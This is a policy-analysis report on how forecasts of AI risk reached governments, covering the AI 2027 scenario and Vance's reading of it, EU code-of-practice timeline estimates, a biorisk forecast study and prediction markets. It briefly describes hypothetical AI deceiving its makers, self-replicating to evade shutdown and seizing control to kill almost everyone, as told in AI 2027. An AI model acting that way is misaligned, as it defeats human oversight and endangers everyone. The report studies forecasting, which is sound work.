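A policymaker has no good reason to prefer either group's extinction estimate, and for many decisions she doesn't need to choose. Suppose a cheap safety rule would remove one hundredth of the risk in a world of eight billion people. The rule would save 300,000 lives in expectation on the superforecasters' estimate and 2.4 million on the experts'. Either figure would justify considerable administrative work. One of the institute's sceptics made the same point, writing that the policy response to a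 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity should be the same as the response to a 25 percent chance.

But the calculation assumes that the figures are roughly right. If the framing effect from the public survey applied in full to the experts, their 3 percent would become three in a hundred million, and the same rule would save two or three lives. Nobody believes the effect is that large among experts, but its actual size is unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt therefore matters more to the official than the eightfold gap in the tournament. A costly rule, such as a ban on open models, needs a justification that would hold even if the percentage were meaningless. Evidence that a particular model helps people make weapons could provide one.

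Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments can prepare without choosing a probability by deciding in advance which observable events would make them reconsider their plans. Examples include an AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI doing more than half of the work of AI research. The METR question in the follow-up study could provide another such event. The sceptics thought it very unlikely that, by 2030, testers would find an AI able to replicate itself and evade shutdown, but they said such a finding would make them ten times more worried. A government could draft its response to that finding now, while the two sides still agree on what it would mean.

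## 2025: a scenario read by the US vice president, and forecasts in the EU's code

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might escape human control within a few years. It consists mostly of explanation, whereas the extinction forecasts of 2023 and 2024 gave officials a percentage with very little explanation. Seven weeks after its publication, JD Vance, the US vice president, said he had read *AI 2027*.

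### How the authors built it

Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he had published a story about the years up to 2026 in which he anticipated widespread use of chatbots, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the site that began as Foretell. Thomas Larsen had worked on AI safety and policy, and Romeo Dean, a student at Harvard, estimated the computing power. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

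Kokotajlo and Lifland have better forecasting records than most people who write about AI can show, but those records are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. Readers remember Kokotajlo's 2021 story because much of it came true, and they forget similar stories that failed. Lifland earned his ranking on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, skill at such questions did not predict forecasters' long-range views.

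The authors wrote one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next, and started over when they disliked where the story had gone. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as company heads and presidents, and collected comments from more than a hundred people.

In the story, an American company trains a series of models that do more and more of its research. Chinese agents steal one of them early in 2027. By March the company has a "superhuman coder", which can do any programming job its best engineer can, much faster and in many copies. By the autumn the AIs are better researchers than any human, a leaked memo shows that the newest one may be deceiving its makers, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to continue. In one ending it does, because China is only months behind, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological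 weapons. In the other, the committee slows development and gets an AI it can trust, which leaves a handful of people with extraordinary power. The vice president wins the 2028 election in that version.

Five research supplements support the scenario, covering computing power, dates, the speed of self-improvement, the goals AIs might acquire, and security. The supplement on dates relies heavily on work by METR, which had found that the length of task an AI can complete half the time was doubling about every seven months, and faster in the most recent models. Suppose, in the simplest version of the reasoning, that the longest such task took a person one hour in March 2025, that the length doubles every five months, and that a superhuman coder must manage tasks of one working month, or 167 hours. Getting from 1 to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 37 months, so the coder would arrive in April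 2028.

AI 2027 also gives a lot of weight to a faster possibility, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The 7.4 doublings then take 5 × (1 − 0.9^7.4) / 0.1 months, or about 27, and the superhuman coder arrives in June 2027. That assumption alone brings the forecast forward by ten months. It also makes the starting point matter oddly little, because even infinitely many doublings take only 50 months in total, so the curve reaches tasks of unlimited length by May 2029 wherever it starts. If AI in March 2025 could have managed only one-second tasks, the same formula would still produce the superhuman coder by late 2028. A physicist who blogs as titotal made this kind of objection in June 2025, and the scenario's authors accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model.

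After the superhuman coder, the story depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors guessed a factor of 5 for the coder and 25 for an AI that surpasses the best human researchers, which would compress a year of progress into about 15 days. No data existed to check such figures, and they are the weakest part of the structure. Sarma and colleagues at RAND later asked for independent scrutiny of influential models of exactly this sort, comparable to what climate models get. (They thanked both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, who distrusts such forecasts, for comments on their review.)

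The title of AI 2027 later caused trouble. The authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected a later date. The median is more useful to planners, but it was in the supporting material, where few people would look.

### What Vance took from it

The *New York Times* covered the scenario on the day it came out. Over a million people read it within weeks, and videos based on it later drew millions of views. On 15 May the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Vance was Douthat's next guest.

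According to a transcript of their conversation, Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat mentioned that his previous guest had prophesied imminent doom, and asked Vance how likely an AI-driven economic revolution was and how much he worried about the downsides. Vance was relaxed about the economy but worried about lonely teenagers talking to chatbots built to hook them, a world where no bank account is secure, and AI disrupting communications in space. Then he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

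Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He added that the American government was not equipped to give moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped Pope Leo would.

Vance mentioned no date or probability, and he didn't name the scenario. The part of his answer that most resembles *AI 2027* is the dilemma about China, which is also the reason the fictional committee gives for carrying on in the ending where everybody dies. There is little support for some readers' conclusion that the scenario had backfired and persuaded the White House to race, since Washington had been treating new technologies as a contest with China for about a decade. There is also little support for the view of others that it was a remarkable success for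 a vice president not to dismiss a pause out of hand, since Douthat brought up the pause.

Vance showed no sign of accepting the scenario's view that AIs would soon do most work. He said that America has more bank tellers than when the cash machine arrived. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* objected that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half, and that driverless taxis already do the "last mile" work Vance wanted to leave to truck drivers. The article also credited him with engaging with AI at all, which it said President Trump and most Democrats were not doing. Vance hadn't changed his mind by August, according to NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job* (2025).

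The case passes the trace test because Vance volunteered that he had read the paper, which Axios' *First look* (2026) identifies as *AI 2027*. It also passes the timing test as far as his reading is concerned. But the expectation that highly capable AI would arrive soon had reached the White House earlier. In March 2025, Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's AI adviser, told the *New York Times* that he expected extremely capable AI within Trump's term.

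The evidence doesn't show that the scenario influenced Vance beyond his reading it and loosely citing it, because policy kept the direction it had before. In February, two months before the scenario came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. In the week of the interview, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate later rejected. The White House plan that followed in July was called *Winning the Race*. More than a year after the interview, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) still found it unclear how his views would translate into policy. Vance convened the heads of the big technology companies in 2026, but TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* attributes this to Mythos, an Anthropic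 model that had found and exploited security flaws by itself.

At least one other White House official paid attention to the scenario. In November 2025, with progress somewhat behind the scenario, Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry about the change of date. Marcus, who had called the scenario a work of fiction from the start, thought the anger was deserved.

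Krishnan's reaction illustrates a problem for anyone who wants governments to use forecasts. Forecasters are supposed to revise their estimates when evidence comes in, and a change of two or three years is small compared with the range of dates the authors had considered possible. But an official who has heard only "2027" will take the revision as an admission that the forecast was wrong. The story and the year in its title reached the White House, and there is no sign that the probabilities did. People read the forecast because of its story, and no vice president is known to have read the median forecasts on Metaculus.

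In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others followed *AI 2027* with a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. Kokotajlo explained on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the group tests a policy by writing out in detail how it would work. In this case, the policy was for the United States and China to make their AI research transparent to each other. This is closer to what a minister needs than *AI 2027* was, because it connects a policy choice to its possible outcome instead of only describing a future. In its report on the plan, Axios introduced the group by saying that the vice president had read its first essay.

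### The EU makes companies forecast

In Europe, AI companies now have to supply some of the forecasts themselves. The EU's 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most advanced models. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement begins in August 2026.

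Each company that signs the code must write a "framework" explaining how it will manage the risks. For each kind of risk, it must define tiers of measurable model capability, including at least one higher than its model has reached. The code names four risks that every company must cover: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

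Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), requires a company's framework to include, for each risk with tiers, "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The company can give these estimates as date ranges or probability distributions, and must justify them and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The English text is in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

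A hypothetical company might have three tiers for cyberattacks. Its best model is in tier two, meaning it can help a skilled attacker. A tier-three model could break into a well-defended network alone. The company would have to estimate when it will reach tier three, for example "between March 2027 and June 2028, most likely in late 2027", and explain that it expects to finish a much larger training run by then. No outside forecaster could match this estimate, because the company knows what it is about to train. The estimate also concerns a defined danger, while the Metaculus questions are about exams and model cars.

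The code's only provision on outside forecasts is that the estimates "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". The wording is ambiguous. If "produced with other providers" applies to the whole list, the drafters meant joint estimates by AI companies. If it applies only to the last item, a company could also use a Metaculus median or an expert survey. Under both readings, companies are free to use none of these sources.

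So far the discussion has favoured the companies' own estimates. The taskforce in which signatories meet the Commission's AI Office discussed forecasting in March 2026. CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants considered combining the companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. Averaging can't remove a bias the companies share, and they may well share one towards later dates, since a company that forecasts an early date invites regulators to ask why it is carrying on.

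Elsewhere in the code, forecasting is one optional method among several. Measure 3.1 lists ways to gather background information on a risk, including expert panels, surveys, and forecasts of trends in computing power, data, energy and algorithmic efficiency. Measure 3.5 requires companies to use their best efforts to collect information for the timeline estimates while their models are in use. The taskforce discussed this kind of monitoring again on 17 July 2026, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

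The AI Office sees the estimates because, under Measure 1.4, companies send it their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, and do the same for every update. For the public, Measure 10.2 has a company publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with the risks, and the company can remove commercially sensitive material. A company would likely consider the date it expects to reach its next dangerous capability commercially sensitive. METR (2025) published a sample framework that companies can copy, with a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", but the template doesn't show what companies have told the Office.

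Probably no one inside the Office has time to use the estimates. The independent experts who led the drafting attached a statement to the final text. They praised the staff but complained that constant urgent deadlines made it "nobody's job" to watch the frontier of AI and think about what it meant for the Office's work. They asked for a foresight unit of people with technical experience and supported enlarging the AI safety unit to 100 staff. Without a foresight unit, officials could neglect the estimates, as happened with the American intelligence market's prices.

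Unlike that market's prices, the estimates come from a company that an official can ask to explain them. The Office can also check them easily. A company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and list what it changed. By the end of 2027 the Office should have two or three dated estimates from each company to compare with the models released in the meantime. Measure 1.1 doesn't require anyone to score the estimates, but one official could do it with a spreadsheet.

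In terms of the four levels, the code is a government decision about forecasts, but there is no public evidence that a particular forecast prompted it. The taskforce's meeting counts as attention because officials spent working time on how to forecast dangerous AI, which they had rarely done before.

### A forecast that compares policies

Somebody has to decide how much danger a biological weapons tier represents before a company can estimate when its model will reach that tier. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this danger in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. Between December 2024 and February 2025, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

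It then asked how the chance would change if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Finally, it asked about two safeguards applied together. Suppliers of synthetic DNA would have to screen orders and customers, and AI companies would keep their models proprietary and protect them against users who try to trick them into helping. The last column of the table converts the median expert's answers to a ten-year risk, assuming the yearly risk stays constant.

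| Situation | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new AI ability | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

In this forecast, the two safeguards remove 1.1 of the 1.2 points that AI adds, and a government could require both. Jason Matheny lacked this kind of conditional forecast in the White House.

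Most participants expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030. The institute then ran the test with SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the yearly risk was already five times the baseline.

An official would be wrong to take them that literally.

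A test score is only a proxy for real help in a laboratory, and people who picture an AI that beats virologists probably also picture one that is better at everything else. Nobody can check a yearly risk of 0.3 percent against experience, and the same people might have given a much lower figure if they had answered in odds. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single row, because the same people answered all the questions on the same scale. Experts and superforecasters were also much closer to each other here than they had been on extinction.

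The study's official use is hard to establish. On 23 July 2025, three weeks after it came out, the White House's AI plan called for federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The study can't be credited with this policy, because the Biden administration had issued a screening framework in 2024 and Trump had ordered a revision of it on 5 May 2025, eight weeks before the study appeared. The institute says it has informed government research and company safety policies in ways it cannot disclose, so outsiders cannot run the other tests of influence.

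### A panel that keeps score

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should produce the track records that one-off surveys can't. It recruited about 340 experts in 2025 and planned to question them for three years. Each survey mixes questions that resolve soon with questions about 2030 and 2040, so that members build a track record before the long-term questions resolve.

In the first surveys, in 2025, experts generally expected large but gradual change. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024, and expected AI to matter about as much as electricity or the car by 2040. The experts gave a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would look most like the institute's "rapid" scenario, in which AI can compress years of research into days and outdo any human software engineer.

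A newspaper could report those answers as experts rejecting the story in *AI 2027* or as experts giving something like it a 23 percent chance. The second description is more useful to officials, because governments routinely prepare for events that are much less likely.

By 2026, enough questions had answers to show that experts and superforecasters on the panel often underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, as forecasters in the institute's earlier tournament had done. But forecasters did not underestimate the results of some trials of how much AI helps people with practical tasks, and there is too little evidence so far to judge their forecasts of adoption, social effects or risk. This distinction matters to a ministry because an expert who underestimates progress on benchmarks may still be right that companies will take years to change how they work.

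The panel also has few members who expect the kind of transformation that the heads of AI companies describe, so its results cannot yet show which side forecasts better. The institute plans to recruit more people who do, and is trying to identify the members with the best record on AI. Knowing who they are would help an official more than the panel's median does. If the median is known to be too late, the official needs either a way to correct it or the names of members whose forecasts are more accurate.

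### What governments cite

The panel suits government documents better than a website's crowd because officials can describe its members by profession. The International AI Safety Report, the review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, cites the Forecasting Research Institute's work. Its second edition, published in February 2026, describes several plausible paths to 2030, in which progress slows or levels off, continues at its present pace, or speeds up dramatically. It does not settle on a date for AGI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published similar scenarios.

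Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, preferred measurements to forecasts. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated, for example, that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. British officials had also preferred checkable trends in their 2023 papers.

Platform medians and market prices are less prominent in such documents than expert panels, scenarios and measured trends. Think tanks make more use of platform and market forecasts. Sarma and colleagues, writing mainly for American policymakers, report that estimates tied to Metaculus's criteria have fallen from about 50 years away to about five. They consider it a real signal that surveys, markets and models of computing power have moved in the same direction, but warn against relying on any single date. They also think agencies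 rarely plan around forecasts unless someone senior makes them.

Ursula von der Leyen, the most senior official to publicly give a forecast date for AI in 2025, did not get it from any of these sources. In May, the same week as Vance's interview, she told a conference on the EU budget that when the current budget was negotiated, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that the Commission now expected this in 2026. She was arguing that the next seven-year budget had to be flexible. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked for the evidence, and the Commission's reply relied largely on statements by the heads of AI companies. In November, dozens of scientists asked her to withdraw the claim.

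Her date was earlier than even the Metaculus forecast for the "weakly general" system. If her staff had consulted the platform, she could have made the same argument for a flexible budget with a date much harder for her critics to attack.

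## 2024 to 2026: betting markets grow, with little money on AI questions

While European officials relied on company heads for AI timelines, two real-money exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, were continuously publishing odds on elections, wars, interest rates and AI companies. Both grew enormously after 2024, but traders put most of their money into sport, so an official looking for odds on AI risk would have found almost none.

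### What people trade

Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) gives the two exchanges' combined trading by month and subject. The table shows the totals for three Julys, with shares calculated from Pew's figures.

| Month | Total trading | Sports | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $0.8 billion | 2% | 91% |
| July 2025 | $2.0 billion | 43% | 13% |
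| July 2026 | $53.0 billion | 79% | 2% |

Total trading grew about 65-fold between July 2024 and July 2026, while trading on politics rose only from about $730 million to $900 million. Comparing these months exaggerates the shift away from politics, because the first fell in a presidential campaign and the second during a football World Cup, but total trading was still $47 billion in August, after the tournament had ended. Trading on politics does rise around elections. Kalshi took more than $2.5 billion on the US midterms of November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms*. The exchange handled about that much in two days of July.

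Some trackers count a contract at the full dollar it might pay, even if the buyer paid five cents for it. On that basis, UA.News' *Kalshi institutional trading volume rises 4,124%*, which relays a report in Fortune, puts sports and parlays (bets that combine several outcomes) at about 85 percent of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November 2026, and financial and economic contracts together at less than 1 percent. Institutions such as funds traded $26.3 billion on Kalshi in October, up from $0.6 billion in April. Karl Whelan, an economist at University College Dublin, suspects that much of the growth comes from funds and bookmakers selling parlays to the public. If so, the growth may do less to correct bad prices than professional trading might be expected to.

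### Schwarz's count of useful markets

Dan Schwarz, the former Metaculus technology chief, tried to measure how much of this trading could help people who aren't betting. For his article in Asterisk, he took every market on the two exchanges from January 2024 to 8 March 2026, plus some older Kalshi markets, about 194,000 in all. He removed categories he considered never useful, such as sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and weather, which left 13,500. He then used his company's AI tools to sort these by purpose and counted 6,797 as potentially useful.

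| Use of a market | Example | Markets | Money traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | Will Pakistan strike India by Friday? | 2,821 | $3.8 billion |
| Interpreting news | Does a closed strait make a recession likelier? | 1,647 | $1.25 billion |
| Forecasting policy | Will the US ban TikTok? | 1,710 | $1.42 billion |
| Holding leaders to their claims | Will the president carry out a threat? | 184 | $173 million |
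| Producing new information | Which laboratory will have the top AI model? | Some dozens on AI | $25 million on AI |

Traders had therefore put about 150 times as much money into markets for monitoring risks, mostly geopolitical ones, as into all the AI markets. Schwarz thinks the risk markets serve people outside the exchanges. Energy traders and shipping companies could follow the odds during the 2026 war with Iran, and journalists quoted those odds.

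But he finds that the markets monitor known risks and do not detect new ones. A story must already be big before enough people trade on it to make the price informative, and he had seen no news report that began with a market price. If he is right, markets are badly suited to giving governments early warning, which is what many backers of AI forecasting want from them. A contract on rogue AI agents, for example, would attract traders only once the agents were in the news, and by then ministers would already know about them.

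Some evidence counts against Schwarz's view. In June 2025 the markets gave a 58 percent chance of American strikes on Iran that week, while many Middle East experts dismissed the idea. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Launches Investigation Into Insider Trading on Prediction Market Platforms* cites a *New York Times* investigation that found more than 80 Polymarket users with suspiciously timed bets, some placed hours before undisclosed American and Israeli operations. Prices can move before the news when someone bets on secret information. Schwarz doesn't count this as new information, since it only makes a private fact public. A government that wants to know what is happening inside AI laboratories might still find it useful, because an employee's bet could be the first outside sign of an accident. But it could hardly rely on such bets, because employees risk being fired, as one at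 OpenAI was in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, and an exchange would need to have listed the right contract beforehand.

Schwarz also tested the exchanges' claim that more money makes prices more accurate. He compared prices with outcomes 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. Heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, roughly a quarter of his sample. He guesses that in shorter markets, entertaining topics may attract badly informed traders first, or a few rich bettors may account for most of the volume. Questions about AI risk mostly run for years, so heavier trading should make their prices more accurate, but most of the money goes into questions that resolve within 90 days.

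Schwarz's commercial interest in AI forecasting matters here too, since he ends by predicting that people will prefer to ask a chatbot about the future. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that his company, FutureSearch, claims to be beating the stock market. He chose the categories and sorted the markets with his own tools, so another analyst might have kept more markets or fewer. Pew's figures independently support what he says about sport. His $25 million figure for AI has less support but looks to be of the right order of magnitude. In January 2026, the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare displayed eight Kalshi markets under "AI", which had together attracted about $4 million.

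### What the AI contracts are about

The most traded AI contracts ask which company is ahead. Others cover release dates, company finances, lawsuits and legislation.

| Contract | Trading recorded | What it could tell an official about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Top AI model in January 2026 (Kalshi) | $1.12 million | Nothing directly |
| Claude 5 released by 31 March 2026 (Polymarket) | $997,000 | Roughly when a more capable model will arrive |
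| When OpenAI will achieve AGI (Kalshi) | $507,000 | A date for an ability, with no measure of harm |
| Anthropic's value when it goes public (Polymarket) | $319,000 | Nothing |
| A law regulating AI before 2026 (Kalshi) | 93,613 transactions | Whether legislators will respond |

Schwarz is scathing about Kalshi's weekly "best AI" markets, which settle on a ranking from Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. He can't imagine a policymaker learning much from them. The prices can also be hard to interpret. PredictMarketCap's *Who Has the Best AI?* gave OpenAI and Anthropic a 49 percent chance each of having the top model in March 2026, and Google 45 percent. These chances add up to 143 percent, perhaps because the site combined prices from two exchanges with different rules.

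Forecasts of release dates are more useful, since a new model may bring new dangers. PredictMarketCap showed a 4 percent chance that Anthropic would release Claude 5 by the end of March and a 22 percent chance by the end of April. Such forecasts might help an agency decide when to have its testers ready. But such agencies can often ask the company, and the EU's AI Office now receives companies' estimates of when their models will reach dangerous abilities.

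The AGI contract most closely resembles the well-known Metaculus questions. In January 2026 it traded at 23 percent for an OpenAI system reaching AGI before 2028 and 40 percent before 2030.

The contract on legislation would have paid if a bill regulating AI, for example by limiting how companies train or use it, became law by the end of 2025. Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks political and financial data, reported a price of 6 percent and a volume of 9,330, and called the market one of the hottest on Kalshi that day. A senator's staff would know more about such a bill's prospects than they could learn from a market this small.

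Government action has moved prices on AI questions. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026, the chance on Polymarket that the company would be worth at least $500 billion that year fell from 90 to 76 percent, then recovered to 83. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that traders seem to have decided the label would do little damage and might not survive in court. An official could learn from these prices how traders judged the Pentagon's move, but not whether Anthropic's models were safe.

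### Why a distant catastrophe has no usable price

An exchange could list a contract on AI catastrophe itself, but the price would be almost meaningless if the deadline were far away. Suppose the contract pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens within 20 years, and every trader believes the chance is 2 percent, wants a return of 4 percent a year, and earns no interest on the money staked.

At 4 percent a year, a dollar paid in 20 years is worth about 46 cents today (1/1.04²⁰). A "yes" buyer who expects 2 cents at the end will pay at most 0.9 cents now, and a "no" buyer who expects 98 cents will pay at most 45 cents. The exchange requires traders to put up their whole potential loss in advance, so the two sides must stake a full dollar between them, but these two would stake only about 46 cents.

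A "no" price of 45 cents corresponds to a "yes" price of 55 cents, so nobody trades at any "yes" price between 0.9 and 55 cents. The market could therefore show a 30 percent chance for years while every trader believed the chance was 2 percent.

The calculation assumes that winners collect at the end of the 20 years, but a catastrophe could come sooner. If the danger is spread evenly over the period, a "yes" buyer would pay up to about 1.4 cents, which hardly narrows the range. Disagreement between traders doesn't narrow it much either. A trader who was certain of a catastrophe in the twentieth year would still pay only 46 cents, too little to attract a "no" buyer. To offer enough, she would have to be almost sure that it was coming within about 15 years.

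Interest on stakes reduces the problem. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, at a rate it can change. If an exchange paid 3 percent a year and traders could reinvest the interest at the same rate, the range of prices at which nobody would trade would shrink to between 1.4 and 29 cents. At 4 percent it would vanish. But nobody can count on a variable rate for 20 years, and a price that depends this heavily on the exchange's interest policy is a poor guide to danger.

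Interest can't solve a second problem: a bet on extinction cannot pay its winner. If half of the 2 percent risk is a risk of extinction, a "yes" buyer will value only the other half, and the price will be about 1 cent even with perfect interest. A trader certain of extinction would have no reason to buy. Some people might still buy in the hope of selling to others who become more frightened, but the price would then measure how frightened traders expect one another to become.

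Short-term contracts on smaller harms avoid most of this problem. Suppose traders believe there is a 10 percent chance that an AI system will shut down a hospital network within a year. On the same assumptions, with no interest, the range of prices at which no one would trade is only 9.6 to 13.5 cents. An official could have some confidence in the price if enough people traded on it.

### The Federal Reserve's paper

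Officials do cite market prices on economic questions. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a staff paper published by the US central bank in February 2026, calls Kalshi's prices a benchmark "valuable to both researchers and policymakers". It compares them with surveys and older financial instruments that track expected interest rates.

National Law Review's *Federal Reserve Researchers Find Prediction Markets Deliver Forecasting Value* reports that Kalshi's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate about three meetings ahead were as good as the bank's own survey of dealers. On the eve of every meeting since 2022, the highest-priced outcome was the one that happened. Kalshi's errors on consumer price inflation were significantly smaller than those of the Bloomberg consensus, and it did not do significantly worse on any measure. Kalshi also offers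 prices on economic growth and unemployment, which previously had no well-traded financial contracts.

Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) quotes the hope of Diercks and colleagues that prediction markets will help with "informing monetary policy decisions". The Fed had not endorsed that view. According to a notice on the paper, it is preliminary and its conclusions are those of Diercks and colleagues alone. In June, Marquez (2026) went further in the trade press, speculating in *Will Warsh utilise prediction markets as research tool in Fed data overhaul?* that the new chairman, Kevin Warsh, might adopt the prices as a data source. This is not evidence that rate-setters have used them. The paper does show that central-bank staff have cited the prices and spent time on them.

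None of the contracts in the study are about AI. A similar study of AI catastrophe would lack the regular official figures and respected rival forecasts that made this one possible.

### Why officials have reasons to keep away

Prediction markets drew a great deal of attention in Washington in 2026, mainly over who was trading on them. In April, prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army special forces soldier who had helped plan the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*, they allege that he bet $33,034 on Polymarket in about 13 trades and made $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty. The alleged conduct resembles what opponents of the Pentagon's cancelled market feared in 2003, that terrorists would profit from attacks they were planning.

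The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates the exchanges, also sued him. Mondaq's *CFTC And Kalshi Announce Enforcement Actions Targeting Prediction Markets* describes this as the agency's first insider-trading complaint over event contracts. The day before, Kalshi had penalised three political candidates for betting on their own races. Two of them had staked less than $100. By November, investigators had also found that a former White House teleprompter operator had used inside information to bet.

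Restrictions on officials followed quickly:

- The White House warned staff and federal employees in April against using Kalshi and Polymarket.
- The Senate voted unanimously on 30 April to ban senators and their staff from trading, with immediate effect, as Mondaq's *Betting On Trouble* (2026) reports.
- Kalshi stopped members of Congress from opening accounts, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers launch insider trading probe into Kalshi and Polymarket*.
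- The governors of New York and Maryland forbade state employees to profit from non-public information on the markets, according to National Law Review's *Public Company Considerations for Prediction Markets*.

The House of Representatives moved more slowly. In May its members could still trade, and its ethics rules didn't require them to disclose their winnings, although the Speaker said he favoured a ban (Iowa Public Radio, *House holds off on prediction market ban despite bipartisan calls for prohibition*, 2026). The Oversight Committee opened an investigation that month and read 1,700 pages of documents. It concluded on 13 November that Congress should limit or ban trading by officials in all three branches (The Block, *House Oversight Chair calls for possible ban*, 2026).

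All these rules restrict trading, so officials may still read and quote prices. But the rules keep the people who know most about AI policy out of the markets, for good reason. Exchanges sometimes go further than the law. Kalshi bars anyone with even indirect influence over an event from trading on it, which excludes legislators from contracts on AI laws and would exclude many of the people building a dangerous model from contracts on that model. In contrast, the traders on the US intelligence agencies' own market were insiders.

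The dispute over gambling gives officials another reason to keep their distance from prediction markets. Several US states argue that sports contracts are illegal gambling, while the CFTC proposed in October to define them as swaps, which are financial contracts that it regulates. The amounts are large enough to matter to state regulators. Pew estimates that sports trading on the two exchanges was about $40 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly equal to legal sports betting in the United States, though the exchanges' figures are global. The research firm H2 Gambling Capital estimates that prediction markets had only 27 percent of the volume of legal sports betting in the first month of the World Cup, which suggests that Pew and H2 count volume differently.

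An agency that quoted Kalshi on AI would be relying on a company that some states accuse of breaking the law. The industry has high-level political connections, since the president's son has become an adviser, but those could make a civil servant more cautious about appearing to promote it. It is hard to know whether these concerns have stopped anyone from citing a market price on AI, because few such prices would be worth citing.

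### Prices in the news

Officials who never visit an exchange can still see its odds in the news. Schwarz lists examples from Reuters on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Bloomberg on tariffs, and the *Wall Street Journal* on a ceasefire with Iran. Kalshi has partnerships with CNN and CNBC, and Polymarket works with Dow Jones, the *Journal*'s publisher.

This coverage reached its largest audience yet during the midterms. Before the polls closed, prices on both exchanges implied that the Democrats had about a 75 percent chance of winning the Senate, and they won it. Kalshi reported that the favourite had won 98 percent of the races it covered. Independent experts replied that most races aren't close, so picking the favourite is easy. The result is weak evidence of how well the markets would forecast AI questions, where outcomes are rarer and no polls exist.

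Schwarz thinks markets are most likely to influence decisions through news coverage. He thinks institutions follow social consensus more than private advice, so a probability that everyone has seen on television may influence a meeting more than a better one that a single official looked up. This could work for AI risk only if exchanges listed contracts on it that journalists wanted to quote. In early 2026, most of the AI prices available to journalists were about which company was ahead.

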